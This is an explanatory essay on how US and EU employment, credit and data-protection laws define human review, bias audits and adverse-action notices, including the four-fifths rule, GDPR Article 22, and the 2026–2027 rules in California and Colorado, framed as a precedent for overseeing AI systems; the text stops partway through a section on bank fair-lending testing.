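# Human review, bias audits and adverse-action notices in employment, credit and housing law as a precedent for AI oversight

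## What these laws require and where they came from

Employment, credit, housing and data-protection laws in the United States and the European Union govern decisions that can change a person's life, and most of them apply whether a manager or a computer decides. Suppose an employer rejects a job applicant after an automated decision tool (software that scores, ranks or classifies people) gives her a low score. The law may require a person to review the decision, someone to audit the tool by comparing its results across many applicants, and the employer to send her a notice that gives reasons or names the source of its data. Few applicants get all three protections, because each comes from different statutes that legislators wrote to solve different problems.

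The reviewer usually works for the deployer, the organisation that uses the tool. Reviewers look at one file at a time, either before the employer decides or after the applicant objects, and can catch errors particular to that file, such as a foreign degree that the software failed to recognise. They are unlikely to notice that the tool scores women lower in general, because any single low score can look reasonable. EU law gives applicants a right to human review when software alone made the decision, but US federal law has no general equivalent for hiring.

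In a bias audit, an auditor compares the outcomes of hundreds or thousands of applications across groups of applicants, typically before the tool goes into use or once a year. The auditor may work for the employer, the developer or an outside firm. The comparison can reveal a pattern that no single application shows, but it cannot establish whether a particular applicant deserved the job. New York City requires audits of some hiring tools, and although federal law does not, it has long given employers a reason to run the same calculations.

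The deployer sends the adverse-action notice around the time of the refusal. An employer that buys a background report on an applicant from an outside agency must give her a copy before rejecting her because of it, and she may discover that the report describes someone else with the same name. A lender that refuses a loan must give its main reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. But no federal statute gives rejected job applicants a general right to reasons, so an employer that scores only what the applicant submitted may owe her no explanation under federal law.

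### The American statutes

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bars employers from discriminating by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Congress passed the Fair Housing Act in 1968, within a week of the assassination of Martin Luther King Jr. The act was meant to stop owners, estate agents and lenders from keeping Black families out of white neighbourhoods by refusing to deal with them, and it covers renting, buying and mortgages.

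The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 addressed the secret files that credit bureaus and investigative agencies kept on people's debts, habits and reputations. The agencies sold reports from these files to lenders, insurers and employers, and the people described usually had no way to learn what the files held or to correct them. The Act required any business that refused someone because of such a report to name the agency that supplied it, so that the person could ask about the file and dispute mistakes. Amendments in 1996 required employers to give the person the report before acting on it. The Act protects the accuracy of the file but does not require the employer's standards to be fair.

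In the early 1970s, lenders commonly refused to lend to married women in their own names, or discounted a wife's income when a couple applied for a mortgage. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 banned credit discrimination by sex and marital status. Amendments in 1976 extended the ban to race, age and other characteristics, and gave applicants the right to a statement of the specific reasons for an adverse decision. Congress expected that having to state reasons would make it harder for lenders to discriminate, and that applicants who learned the reasons could fix the problem or point out a mistake.

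These duties fall on the firm that makes the decision. In *The Fair Lending Model*, a study of how US lenders test for discrimination, Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) note that fair lending law covers institutions that extend credit to consumers but not, for instance, vendors of credit scores. They also note that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, relies almost entirely on complaints from people who believe an employer has wronged them. Financial regulators, by contrast, have supervisory power, which lets them routinely send examiners into a bank without first suspecting anything and direct it to correct weaknesses. Rejected job applicants therefore have to detect much of the discrimination themselves, which is hard if they never learn that software scored them.

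### Disparate impact and the four-fifths rule

Title VII, the Fair Housing Act and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act all forbid disparate treatment, which means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic such as race or sex. Proving it requires evidence of intent. Disparate impact, which can be proved without such evidence, occurs when a practice has an unequal and unjustified effect on a protected group. For example, an employer might unintentionally shut out a group by adopting an unjustified requirement that applies to everyone but that members of the group meet less often.

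The doctrine came out of a dispute over job tests. Duke Power, a utility company, required a high school diploma or a passing score on a general intelligence test for jobs it had formerly reserved for white employees. White applicants met these requirements far more often than Black applicants, who had long received an inferior education in segregated schools. The lower court found no intent to discriminate, and the company paid two-thirds of the tuition for employees who wanted high school training. The Supreme Court nevertheless ruled unanimously against the company in *Griggs v. Duke Power Company* (1971). Chief Justice Burger wrote that good intent does not redeem tests that operate as "built-in headwinds" for minority groups and are unrelated to the work. Duke Power had never seriously studied whether its requirements predicted performance, and employees who met neither requirement had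 continued to do the same jobs satisfactorily.

*Griggs* left employers with two practical questions: how large a gap in hiring matters, and what evidence justifies it. Federal agencies disagreed about the answers. By the end of 1976 the government had two different sets of guidelines in force, as the EEOC recounts in *Adoption by Four Agencies of Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (1978). The Uniform Guidelines of August 1978 replaced them with one procedure. It starts from the selection rate, the share of a group's applicants whom the employer selects, and turns it into an impact ratio:

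Impact ratio = selection rate of the group ÷ selection rate of the most-selected group

Suppose the employer in the opening example selected 60 of 200 male applicants and 36 of 150 female applicants. The selection rate is 60/200 = 0.30 for men and 36/150 = 0.24 for women, so the impact ratio for women is 0.24/0.30 = 0.80.

Under the four-fifths rule, agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.80 as evidence of "adverse impact", the guidelines' term for a substantially different rate of selection. This employer passes. A worked example with a ratio of exactly 80 percent also passes in the EEOC's *Uniform Employee Selection Guidelines Interpretation and Clarification (Questions and Answers)*. If the employer had selected one fewer woman, its ratio would have been 0.78, below the threshold.

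The agencies call this a rule of thumb. It is a screening guide, and the ratio alone can neither prove unlawful discrimination nor rule it out. The EEOC gives one example of a misleadingly low ratio and one of a misleadingly high ratio. In the first, an employer picks three of 20 men and one of 10 women. The ratio is 0.67, well below the threshold, but four selections are too few to support any conclusion. In the second, an employer bans applicants with arrest records, which would disqualify 10 percent of Hispanic applicants and 4 percent of non-Hispanic white applicants based on nationwide figures. The selection rates are then 90 and 96 percent, and the ratio is 0.94, well above the threshold. But Hispanic applicants are two and a half times as likely to be disqualified, and the agencies would find adverse impact.

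The ratio does not account for sample size. In the example of the 200 men and 150 women, if both sexes really had equal chances, the probability of a gap at least this large would be about 0.21 under a standard significance test, so the evidence of a real difference is weak. If every figure were ten times larger, the ratio would still be 0.80, but the probability would fall below one in ten thousand. The guidelines compare men with women and each racial group with the one that has the highest selection rate, but they do not require comparing, say, Black women with white men. An audit that follows them exactly could therefore miss a disadvantage that comes from the combination of race and sex.

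An employer whose procedure fails the screen can change it or justify it, and most of the guidelines concern justification, which industrial psychologists call validation. The employer might show a statistical relationship between test scores and later job performance, or show that the test is a sample of the work, as a typing test is for a typist. It must also look for alternatives, and where two procedures serve it about equally well, the guidelines call for the one with less adverse impact (EEOC, 2024). The impact ratio was originally the start of an inquiry into whether a test measured anything relevant to the job, and an audit that only calculates the ratio omits that inquiry.

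The federal government is now withdrawing its disparate-impact rules and guidelines. On June 9, 2026 the Justice Department announced an opinion from its Office of Legal Counsel (2026) that the EEOC's disparate-impact guidelines are unconstitutional because they pressured employers into racial discrimination. The opinion also makes the employer's defence much easier. It treats background checks and aptitude tests as presumptively job-related and would impose liability only for irrational or arbitrary practices, whereas *Griggs* had required the employer to show a "manifest relationship" between the requirement and the job. The Office of Personnel Management has since removed the Uniform Guidelines from its own hiring regulations. The EEOC planned to rescind its interpretive guidelines in November 2026, effective January 2027, according to the National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda*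 (2026). In lending, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has removed disparate impact from the regulation that implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, though Black and colleagues note that courts have consistently found it in the statute itself.

None of this repeals Title VII. Congress wrote disparate impact into the statute in 1991, and the National Law Review stresses that private plaintiffs and state agencies can still enforce it. Employers stand to lose the accepted method of proving that a test is job-related. *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (Burrows, 2026) rejects the opinion's premise. Burrows, who chaired the EEOC from 2021 to 2025, points out that the law forbids only unjustified disparities and lets employers use requirements that are job-related. This describes the statute correctly, but the worry about incentives has some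 historical basis. In 1978 the EEOC described employers who met the four-fifths rule by hiring enough women and minority applicants overall, and who could then keep using a test that screened such applicants out. The guidelines largely tolerated this because they told agencies to look first at the "bottom line" of the whole process. The Supreme Court held in *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982) that a balanced bottom line is no defence against a claim by someone the test excluded.

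### The European line

In Europe, rules on automated decisions grew out of data protection. In 1974 the newspaper *Le Monde* revealed a French government plan, code-named SAFARI, to link the files of separate public agencies through a single identification number. The outcry led to France's data-protection law of January 1978, which set up an independent regulator and restricted the use of automated profiles. Courts could not base an assessment of a person's behaviour on such a profile, and public authorities and private firms could not use one as the sole basis for a decision. The law also let people learn and challenge the reasoning behind automated processing when someone used its results against them.

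The 1995 Data Protection Directive extended the idea to the rest of the EU. Its main purpose was to harmonize national privacy laws so that data could move freely between member states, but Article 15 also gave people a right not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated evaluation of matters such as creditworthiness or performance at work. The European Commission feared that human decision-makers would defer to a computer's output because it looked objective, a tendency researchers now call automation bias.

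Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, covers fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. A deployer may make such decisions only where a contract requires them, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. Where the basis is a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises such decisions must include its own suitable safeguards.

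The American discrimination statutes apply to a decision's effect on a group, whether a person or a machine made the decision. Article 22 of the GDPR applies only if no human took part, so an employer can avoid it by adding a person to the process. Current rules differ on how much that person must do.

### When a person can step in

A human can enter the process before a decision takes effect, after the affected person asks for reconsideration, or as a monitor of a system that is already running. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) separates these roles by what happens if the human does nothing. When a hiring system cannot send a rejection until a recruiter approves it, the recruiter is a "gate". When the system sends rejections by itself unless a recruiter stops them within the hour, the recruiter is a "switch". If the recruiter is absent, the first system sends no rejections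 and the second sends all of them, yet a well-known scale of automation places the two arrangements only one step apart.

Review is nominal when a person formally approves the output but lacks the time, information, skill or authority to change it. A recruiter who approves 300 rejections in ten minutes is still a necessary part of each decision in Baum and Laux's causal sense, but has too little time to review them properly. Baum and Laux say that a person in that position also needs the information, capacity and authority to use it.

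Review on request applies to a decision already in effect, and it happens only if the applicant asks for it. She can ask only if she knows that a decision was made and has some idea of what went wrong, so these laws often pair review rights with notices. The reviewer therefore sees only the cases that people contest.

Someone who monitors a system in real time may be able to stop a particular decision, but someone who reads the logs each week can change only how the system treats later applicants. Most bias audits have the same limitation. Baum and Laux also describe an approach in which people set limits before the system acts and revise them with experience. They give the example of a car's emergency brake, which works too fast for any driver to intervene but has a sensitivity setting that a person can adjust beforehand. They suggest that advance limits may still work for AI agents, which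 pursue a goal through many actions of their own, too fast and too numerous for a person to respond to one at a time.

### What kind of precedent this is

Employment and credit law offers AI oversight a set of institutional designs that governments have tested on real firms for decades, at a known cost and with failures that researchers can study. It is a precedent in that sense, not in the legal sense of a court decision that binds later courts, and *Griggs* will not settle how a company must supervise an AI agent. It is an open question which of these designs, if any, could keep working when the system under review acts on its own and may be more capable than the people who check it.

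How useful these laws are as a precedent for AI oversight depends on what they have achieved so far, and there are three main views. The first is that they created working oversight. The best evidence for this comes from banks, where decades of examination have produced permanent teams that test lending models for discrimination. The second is that the laws mostly produce formalities, such as sign-offs and published ratios, that satisfy the wording of a rule but change few decisions. The third is that notice and appeal are valuable because they let people contest what an organisation does to them, so the laws shouldn't be judged by whether they catch errors. More than one of these views could be true, each for a different part of the laws. For example, a bank examiner may have real influence over a lender while a recruiter's approval has no effect. But the views lead to different advice about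 AI. Notice and appeal require an identifiable person who has received a decision and can object to it, and there may be no such person when an AI agent spends a night changing a company's software.

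## How current rules define a real human review

To rule out nominal review, lawmakers have to define what a real review involves. Their definitions draw on six requirements: the information the reviewer considers, the time available, the reviewer's competence, the authority to change the outcome, independence from whoever made the first decision, and a record of the review. Most laws cover only some of these. Laws also differ in the legal effect of a qualifying review. Under the GDPR and California's privacy regulations, a qualifying review before the decision exempts that decision from the rules on automated decisions, so the definition also determines whether an applicant has any right to object.

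### Meaningful involvement under the GDPR

Article 22 of the GDPR applies only to decisions "based solely on automated processing". The regulation's recitals, which explain its purpose, give online recruiting without human intervention as an example. But the article does not define "solely", and it sets no standard for the human involvement that would take a decision outside its scope. Read literally, it would exempt an employer whose recruiter clicks "confirm" on every rejection.

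In 2018 the Article 29 Working Party, then the joint body of Europe's data-protection authorities, warned in its *Guidelines on Automated Individual Decision-Making and Profiling* that a firm cannot avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by fabricating human involvement. If an employee routinely applies the tool's output without any real influence on the result, the decision is still solely automated. For a review to count, the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. The Working Party also told firms to use the impact assessment that the GDPR requires for high-risk processing to record how far people take part in the decision and at what stage.

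The guidelines set no minimum for the reviewer's time. The UK's Information Commissioner's Office, which applies a version of the same law, looks at how reviewers behave. Under its guidance, a firm may in effect be making solely automated decisions if its reviewers routinely agree with the tool and the firm cannot show that they assessed the tool's output. A firm would find it harder to meet this test just by listing review duties in a job description. Routine agreement is ambiguous evidence, though, because the tool may usually be right or the reviewers may have stopped checking it.

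A similar standard applies to review on request. When Article 22 allows a firm to decide automatically and the person asks for human intervention, the guidelines call for a thorough assessment of all the relevant data, including anything new the person supplies. The firm normally has one month to respond and can take two more for complex requests. If an applicant's file received a qualifying review before the rejection, she has no Article 22 right to another. She often cannot tell whether it did, because the firm's specific duty to explain the logic of automated decisions is also tied to Article 22. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this gap in 2023 by ruling that a credit score can itself be the automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it.

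In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of its Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. The current article gives people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions, and regulators treat this right as a general ban with exceptions. The proposed version would allow such decisions under the same three conditions as the current exceptions (contract, legal authorisation or explicit consent).

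The proposal's larger change would let a firm rely on the contract exception even if a person could have made the decision. Under the 2018 guidelines, automation is not "necessary" for a contract if a less intrusive method would work just as well, so an employer with a workable manual process cannot easily claim the exception. The proposal would keep the rights to human intervention and to contest the result. More people would therefore deal with a human only after a refusal, and only if they asked.

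### Platform workers

The EU took a different approach for people who find work through apps, such as couriers and ride-hailing drivers. Member states had until December 2, 2026 to write the Platform Work Directive of 2024 into national law. The directive applies to decisions that an automated system makes or supports, so a platform cannot escape its duties by having a dispatcher approve the system's output. It also requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account.

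The directive also covers reviewers' position at work in more detail than Article 22. Platforms must employ enough people to oversee their systems effectively, and those people must have the competence, training and authority to do so, including the authority to override an automated decision. Platforms may not dismiss or discipline them for using that authority. A reviewer who fears for her job has less authority in practice than on paper, a problem that neither Article 22 nor the 2018 guidelines address. The staffing duty also indirectly affects how much time reviewers have for each case, because one person cannot properly review 300 suspensions in a morning.

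If a platform suspends a courier because its software flagged possible fraud, it must give the courier written reasons by the day the suspension takes effect and name a contact person with whom the courier can discuss the decision. If the courier asks for a review, the platform has two weeks to send a precise and substantiated written reply. If the decision violated the courier's rights, the platform must correct it or, if that is impossible, pay compensation.

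The directive does not, however, define what it means for a human to "take" a decision. A manager who receives a list of 200 suspected fraudsters and suspends them all has arguably taken 200 decisions. The courier's best protection against this may be the written reasons, which would be hard to write for a file nobody had opened, although software can draft them too.

### California's three-part test

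California's privacy regulations on automated decisions apply from January 1, 2027. They cover businesses above certain thresholds, such as about $28 million in annual revenue or personal information on 100,000 consumers or households. In *A view from DC*, Zweifel-Keegan (2026) compares the regulations with Colorado's new law and finds that California defines automated decision-making technology relatively narrowly. The technology must replace or substantially replace human decision-making, which it does when a business relies on its output for a significant decision and no person is sufficiently involved.

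Under the regulations' test for human involvement, the reviewer must know how to interpret and use the output, analyse it alongside any other relevant information, and be free to depart from the output based on that analysis. The first requirement is more specific than the European guidelines. A recruiter with 20 years' experience could be competent to choose among candidates and still not know whether a match score of 62 is low, or what the tool measured to produce it. The test does not specify how long the analysis must take or whether the reviewer may report to the manager who wants the job filled.

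If an employer meets all three parts, the regulations don't treat its tool as automated decision-making technology. Suppose two large employers in California buy the same résumé-scoring tool. One uses it to reject the bottom half of applicants automatically. That employer must notify applicants before it collects the information it plans to process, and must explain on request how the tool handled their information and what output it produced. It may also have to let them opt out or appeal. The other employer trains a recruiter to interpret the scores, gives her the full applications and lets her advance anyone she likes. None of these duties apply to its use of the tool.

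That outcome is defensible if the recruiter really reviews each application, because applicants then get what an appeal would have offered, and get it before the decision. The incentive could lead some employers to hire and train better reviewers. But the employer is the first to judge whether its own reviewer qualifies. An applicant who receives no notice has little reason to suspect that a tool scored her, so she is unlikely to complain that the recruiter merely followed it. An employer can therefore get the same exemption for a nominal review as for a thorough one, as long as nobody finds out.

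The rights to opt out and to appeal are also limited in hiring. Businesses can generally choose either to let people opt out in advance or to offer an appeal to someone with the authority to overturn the decision. Zweifel-Keegan explains that they don't have to offer either if they use the tool only to assess an applicant's ability to do the job and it works for that purpose without unlawful discrimination. A rejected applicant in California could therefore have the right to learn how the tool scored her but not to have a person review the decision.

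### Corroboration under SB 947

California's legislature has twice passed separate rules for employers. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the first bill, SB 7, in October 2025. He objected that it would require businesses to give notice of even innocuous tools and would restrict their use too broadly, and he wanted to see how well the privacy regulations worked before adding to them. He signed its successor, SB 947, on September 30, 2026, and it takes effect on July 1, 2027. SB 947 requires employers to notify workers after using a tool in a decision about them, instead of announcing every tool in advance.

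SB 947 also requires employers to corroborate a tool's output with other evidence, and it sets penalties for violating its duties. The corroboration requirement is stricter than the privacy regulations, which let a reviewer analyse "other relevant information", find that it shows nothing either way and still follow the output. To corroborate the output, an employer needs other evidence that supports it. If warehouse software reports that a worker was idle for two hours, for example, a supervisor might check the maintenance log and find that the worker's forklift had broken down. If nothing besides the software suggests that the worker was idle, the employer has not corroborated the report.

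The value of corroboration depends on how independent the evidence is. A second report from the same faulty sensor would match the first without confirming it. The duty to corroborate suits factual claims, such as whether someone was at work, better than predictions. It is less clear what, other than the reviewer's own opinion, could corroborate a score that forecasts how well a person will perform next year.

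### Colorado's replacement law

Colorado passed a broader law before either of these measures. Its 2024 Artificial Intelligence Act was meant to protect people from algorithmic discrimination in consequential decisions, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* page. Governor Jared Polis signed it but publicly asked the legislature to revisit it. After repeated deadlocks, a working group Polis convened in 2025 produced a new framework, which the legislature adopted largely intact, according to the law firm Ogletree Deakins. The new law, SB 26-189, repealed the 2024 Act before the Act's postponed start date of June 30, 2026.

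SB 26-189 takes effect on January 1, 2027 and focuses on notice and individual rights. The employment law firm Littler groups an employer's duties into prior notice, a process for people who receive an adverse decision, and three years of record-keeping. The process includes rights to correct data and to "meaningful human review". Unlike California's regulations, the law has no exemption for small businesses, and it applies to nonprofits.

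Colorado's law also covers tools that leave the decision to a person. It applies to technology that processes personal data to make, guide or assist a consequential decision, provided that the output "materially influences" the decision, meaning that it is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome. The law excludes some functions, including spam filtering, cybersecurity and narrow procedural tasks that generate no prediction about a person. A résumé score that a recruiter considers alongside an interview could easily qualify, although the same score would probably fall outside California's regulations.

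Applying a law with this threshold requires determining what influenced another person's decision. A recruiter who sees a low score, reads the application and then rejects the applicant may not know whether the score mattered. Colorado's attorney general, who had to write rules to implement the law, addressed this problem through the burden of proof.

### The presumption and its rebuttal

The attorney general adopted the rules on November 19, 2026. Rule 6.2 presumes that an output materially influenced the decision if it ranks, scores or classifies a person, or makes a recommendation about them, and the deployer reviewed it before or during the decision-making process. *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026), a newsletter article for recruiters, explains that if the recruiter saw the score, the state assumes that it mattered.

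The employer can rebut the presumption with evidence about the person who made the decision. That person should have independently analysed substantial information other than the output, with the time reasonably necessary to do so, and should have had expertise in the subject and the authority to conduct their own review. Evidence that the employer made a decision inconsistent with the output also counts.

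Rule 6.3 applies this to hiring. A manager examines work samples, interviews every candidate and looks at their AI scores. The presumption applies because the manager saw the scores during the decision, but the manager can probably rebut it with evidence of the review. If the manager instead hires the top name on a ranked list without looking at anything else, the manager has no evidence to rebut the presumption.

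A Colorado employer that shows its tool did not materially influence a decision is in much the same position as one that meets California's test, because the duties that depend on material influence do not apply. Colorado keeps California's incentive to use human review but makes it harder to benefit from. The employer needs evidence of what the reviewer did, including evidence about time, and its argument fails without it. Staney doubts that many recruiting teams could produce such evidence today, and says that in 20 years in the industry he cannot remember anyone asking a recruiter to show how they had decided on a candidate.

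Even with the presumption, the employer is still the first to judge whether the tool is covered. An employer confident of its evidence may send the applicant nothing, and she may never learn that there was a presumption to rebut. The evidence matters only once the attorney general asks for it. The presumption settles only whether the tool is covered, not whether the employer discriminated or did anything else wrong.

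An employer could also avoid the presumption by hiding the score from the manager until the decision is final. This would be a sensible design for an employer worried about automation bias, since a manager cannot defer to a score she has not seen. But it removes the time savings that employers usually buy these tools for. It also does not help an employer whose tool filters out applicants before any person sees them, because the output then determines the result without a reviewer.

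### One applicant's timetable

On Monday, March 1, 2027, an employer in Denver rejects an applicant. Its tool had scored her 41 out of 100 because it failed to recognise her foreign degree. The hiring manager saw the score, skimmed her application and kept no notes. The employer cannot rebut the presumption, so it owes her the full process. Staney gives the deadlines in the adopted rules, and the dates below assume they run in calendar days from the triggering event.

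| Date | What happens | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| March 1 | The employer rejects her | |
| March 31 | Last day for the employer to send the disclosure | 30 days from the decision |
| April 5 | She asks for more information and a human review | |
| April 15 | Last day to confirm the review request | 10 days from the request |
| April 20 | Last day to supply the information | 15 days from the request |
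| May 20 | Last day to complete the review | 45 days from the request |

The disclosure must describe the decision in plain language and explain the tool's role and her rights. The further information covers the tool's developer and version and the types, categories and sources of the personal data it used. She might learn from this that the tool had recorded her as having no degree. She can have that factual error corrected, but not the score itself, because the law excludes opinions, predictions and scores from the right to correct. Her score could rise only if the tool were run again on the correct data, though the reviewer could also set the score aside.

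If the employer uses all the time it has, the review ends 80 days after the rejection, and by then someone else may have the job. A courier under the Platform Work Directive would have a written reply within two weeks of asking. The Colorado Department of Law's August draft, *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), also included a duty to suspend an adverse outcome during a review where possible. The US Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, objected in *Comment on Colorado ADMT* (Crenshaw, 2026) that this duty could significantly delay hiring. That is a reasonable objection for an employer with one vacancy and several dissatisfied applicants. But without a pause, an applicant whose review succeeds may get little more than an apology and a chance to apply again.

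The statute also limits the right to review to what is "commercially reasonable", which gives an employer with 20,000 rejected applicants an argument for refusing some requests. The August draft presumed review to be commercially reasonable for decisions about a "basic human need". The Chamber warned that this undefined phrase could cover every employment decision. It wanted the statutory limit to remain a real constraint, not just shift the burden of proof. The dispute matters most in high-volume hiring, where individual review costs the most in total and employers rely most heavily on software.

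Under the adopted rules, AI "may not assist" in the review, so a reviewer cannot ask a second model to summarise the file or look for errors in the first model's score. The ban makes sense because two models may miss the same errors, and a reviewer could defer to the second as readily as to the first. The rule works reasonably well for job applications, which a competent person can read unaided, but it would constrain reviewers more if the work were too long or technical to review without help.

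### Objections from business and from privacy groups

The legal blog Byte Back (2026) describes the August proposal as the attorney general's first formal step in implementing the new law. The proposal offered two definitions of material influence. One would cover almost any output with more than a "trifling" effect. The Chamber preferred the other, which required the output to be a substantial factor, and the attorney general chose that one in the October draft. But each draft contained the presumption, and the Chamber kept objecting to it.

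In October the presumption applied when the decider had reviewed the output and made a decision consistent with it. The Chamber argued in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026) that this confused correlation with causation. It said a trained reviewer who independently reached the same conclusion as an accurate tool would trigger the presumption, so the rule would penalise accuracy and weaken the incentive for human review. The Chamber asked the attorney general to remove the consistency condition and base the standard on the reviewer's authority, understanding and independent analysis.

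The adopted rule no longer contains that condition, but this is hardly the change the Chamber wanted, because the presumption now covers every reviewed score, including those the decider rejected. Consistency now matters only as evidence for the employer, whose case is helped by showing that a decision went against the output. The Chamber is right that agreement does not prove influence, but an outsider cannot tell whether a reviewer agreed after careful thought or simply followed the score. Only the employer can keep a record of the difference, which is a good reason to make it produce the evidence. This is a weaker reason to give credit for disagreement, since an employer could tell its recruiters to depart from the tool now and then.

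The August draft had a similar flaw in its standard for review on request, which treated a full reversal as a sign that the review had been meaningful. The Chamber pointed out that this could imply that a reviewer who upheld a decision had not done a meaningful review. It asked for a statement that upholding a decision does not by itself show that a review was meaningless. That request seems reasonable, because if a tool is right about 95 of 100 applicants who appeal, a perfect reviewer will uphold 95 decisions.

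Business groups also disputed who may review. In August the attorney general proposed that the reviewer must not be a subordinate of the original decision-maker and must be protected from retaliation. The Chamber replied that the statute requires only a trained person with authority to override, and that small firms and specialised fields may have few people to choose from. SIFMA (2026), which represents the securities industry, argued that reviewers should be judged on competence and authority, not organisational separation. A firm of six people would struggle to find an independent reviewer. The case for separation is much stronger in a large firm, because a junior recruiter who overturns her manager's rejection takes a risk that formal authority does not remove.

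The Chamber objected that the ban on AI assistance would be extremely costly for firms that handle thousands of adverse decisions, and noted that AI-assisted review is already standard practice in insurance and financial services. It complained that the state had published no quantitative estimate of compliance costs. It also feared that detailed records of each review, naming the reviewer and the evidence considered, would be used against firms in lawsuits. Under the adopted rules, however, an employer can also use such records to rebut the presumption.

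Others in industry wanted a threshold closer to California's. CCIA (2026), a trade association for technology companies, argued that Colorado's "non-de minimis" standard was significantly lower than California's "replace or substantially replace". It proposed presuming that general-purpose AI tools do not trigger the law if a human retains full authority over the decision, even if that person refers to the output. This would reverse Colorado's burden of proof, because formal authority would exempt the employer unless an applicant or regulator showed that the person never used it. The European guidelines tried to prevent this reliance on formal authority by requiring actual influence over the result.

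Privacy and consumer groups thought the law too weak. In July, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), the Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay asked the attorney general to close loopholes in it. Their recommendations included a broader definition of "consequential decision" and a clearer account of what qualifies as an "adverse outcome" (EPIC, 2026). They pressed for stronger rules again in October, when EPIC counsel Kara Williams testified at the public hearing.

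The right to human review arises only after an adverse outcome, which the law describes as a denial, termination, revocation or material reduction of access, or materially less favourable terms. An employer might never formally reject an applicant, and instead leave her low-ranked application unread until the job is filled, without telling her. If that is not an adverse outcome, she has no right to a review, however strict the standard for reviewers. The attorney general can clarify such cases through rulemaking, but cannot extend the rules far beyond the decisions the legislature chose to cover. SIFMA had already argued that several of the draft provisions exceeded the office's authority.

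### Enforcement and the xAI lawsuit

Only the attorney general can enforce SB 26-189, and the law creates no new right for individuals to sue. If a violation can be fixed, the attorney general must first give the deployer notice and 60 days to fix it, according to the Colorado General Assembly. If the Denver employer ignored the May 20 deadline and the attorney general sent a notice the next day, the employer could complete the review without penalty until July 20, 141 days after the rejection.

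For now the attorney general cannot bring such a case. Elon Musk's company xAI sued Colorado over the 2024 Act on April 9, 2026, and the US Justice Department intervened a few weeks later, according to the training company AI CERTs. The legislature replaced the Act the month after xAI sued, but enforcement was still suspended in October, as Mills (2026) reported in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*. Staney wrote on December 3 that a court order keeps enforcement on hold until two weeks after the judge rules, and cautioned that the rules had been adopted but were not yet final. Unless the judge rules by December 18, SB 26-189 will take effect on January 1 while the attorney general, the only official who can enforce it, is still barred from doing so.

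The Chamber had asked for a delay of at least twelve months after final publication, and SIFMA had asked for an enforcement date of January 1, 2028. In October the attorney general offered only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while firms adjusted. The Chamber objected that such a statement is not binding. While the court order lasts, businesses have more relief from enforcement than the attorney general offered, but their duties under the statute still begin in January.

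### Where the tests differ

The tests in the table are most similar on authority and differ most on time and independence. For Colorado, the table uses the evidence that rebuts the presumption, because that standard applies to the person who makes the original decision.

| | GDPR guidelines | Platform Work Directive | California privacy regulations | Colorado rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information | All relevant data | No general standard | The output and other relevant information | Substantial information besides the output |
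| Time | No standard | Enough staff for effective oversight | No standard | Time reasonably necessary |
| Competence | Able to change the decision | Competence and training | Knows how to interpret and use the output | Subject-matter expertise |
| Authority | To change the decision | To override the system | To make or change the decision | To conduct an independent review |
| Independence | No standard | Protection from dismissal and discipline | No standard | Independent analysis of the case |
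| Records | Extent of human involvement, in the impact assessment | Written reasons and reply | Not part of the test | Evidence of the review, or the presumption stands |

Authority is the easiest of these to provide, because an employer can grant it in one sentence of a job description. Time is harder to provide, since reviewing 3,000 applications at ten minutes each takes 500 hours, or about a quarter of a year's work for one person. Of the four, only Colorado makes the individual reviewer's time part of the test, and "reasonably necessary" doesn't specify how much time is required.

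The rules also define competence differently. A recruiter in California must understand the tool's output, while one in Colorado needs expertise in the subject of the decision. A good reviewer needs both kinds of knowledge, because she may otherwise overlook a good candidate or fail to notice when the tool is working outside its limits.

All four tests concern the conditions of review. None requires a deployer to measure how often its reviewers catch the tool's mistakes, for instance by adding files with known errors to their queue. An employer could pass every test in the table even if its reviewers missed most of the tool's mistakes.

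## The view that these laws built working oversight

US regulators have long expected lenders to test their scoring models for discrimination, whereas human review rules focus on the person who checks a decision. People who think legal duties can create a lasting capacity to check algorithms use this testing as their main evidence. They argue that banks' testing departments have fixed procedures and some power to get a model changed, and that firms without such duties rarely build anything similar.

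### Inside the fair lending departments

Black and colleagues provide the first empirical account of how these departments work. They interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside specialists from dozens of organisations. After six pilot interviews, they wrote separate questions for each group. For example, they asked engineers about techniques and metrics, and lawyers about how disparate impact doctrine affected testing. One researcher analysed each transcript and a second checked the interpretation.

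Every interviewee at a lender covered by the law described a designated fair lending unit. Almost all believed they had to test models for discrimination, and their firms always had a procedure for it. The participants credited the law. A lawyer at one lender said that without the legal risk "we wouldn't even do this review". Another participant, who knew the insurance industry, had seen no regular bias testing there and thought insurers would not start until someone required it. This is only one person's observation, but insurers also price risk with statistical models and answer to regulators, so technical skill and a general habit of compliance do not seem to be enough without a specific duty.

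The researchers approached more than 100 people, partly through their own professional networks, and those who agreed to talk may care more about fair lending than their colleagues do. None of those interviewed came from smaller lenders or state regulators. Participants may also have described their work flatteringly, although many criticised their employers at length. The most serious limitation is that interviews can't establish how many models lenders changed or how many more people got loans, only that lenders look for fairer models and why.

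### How a lender tests a model

Suppose a bank has built a model to approve or refuse credit card applications. Its fair lending staff first rate the model's risk, which is higher the more directly the output affects a consumer. This model determines who gets a card, so it gets the most thorough testing. A model that forecasts call centre volume would get much less testing.

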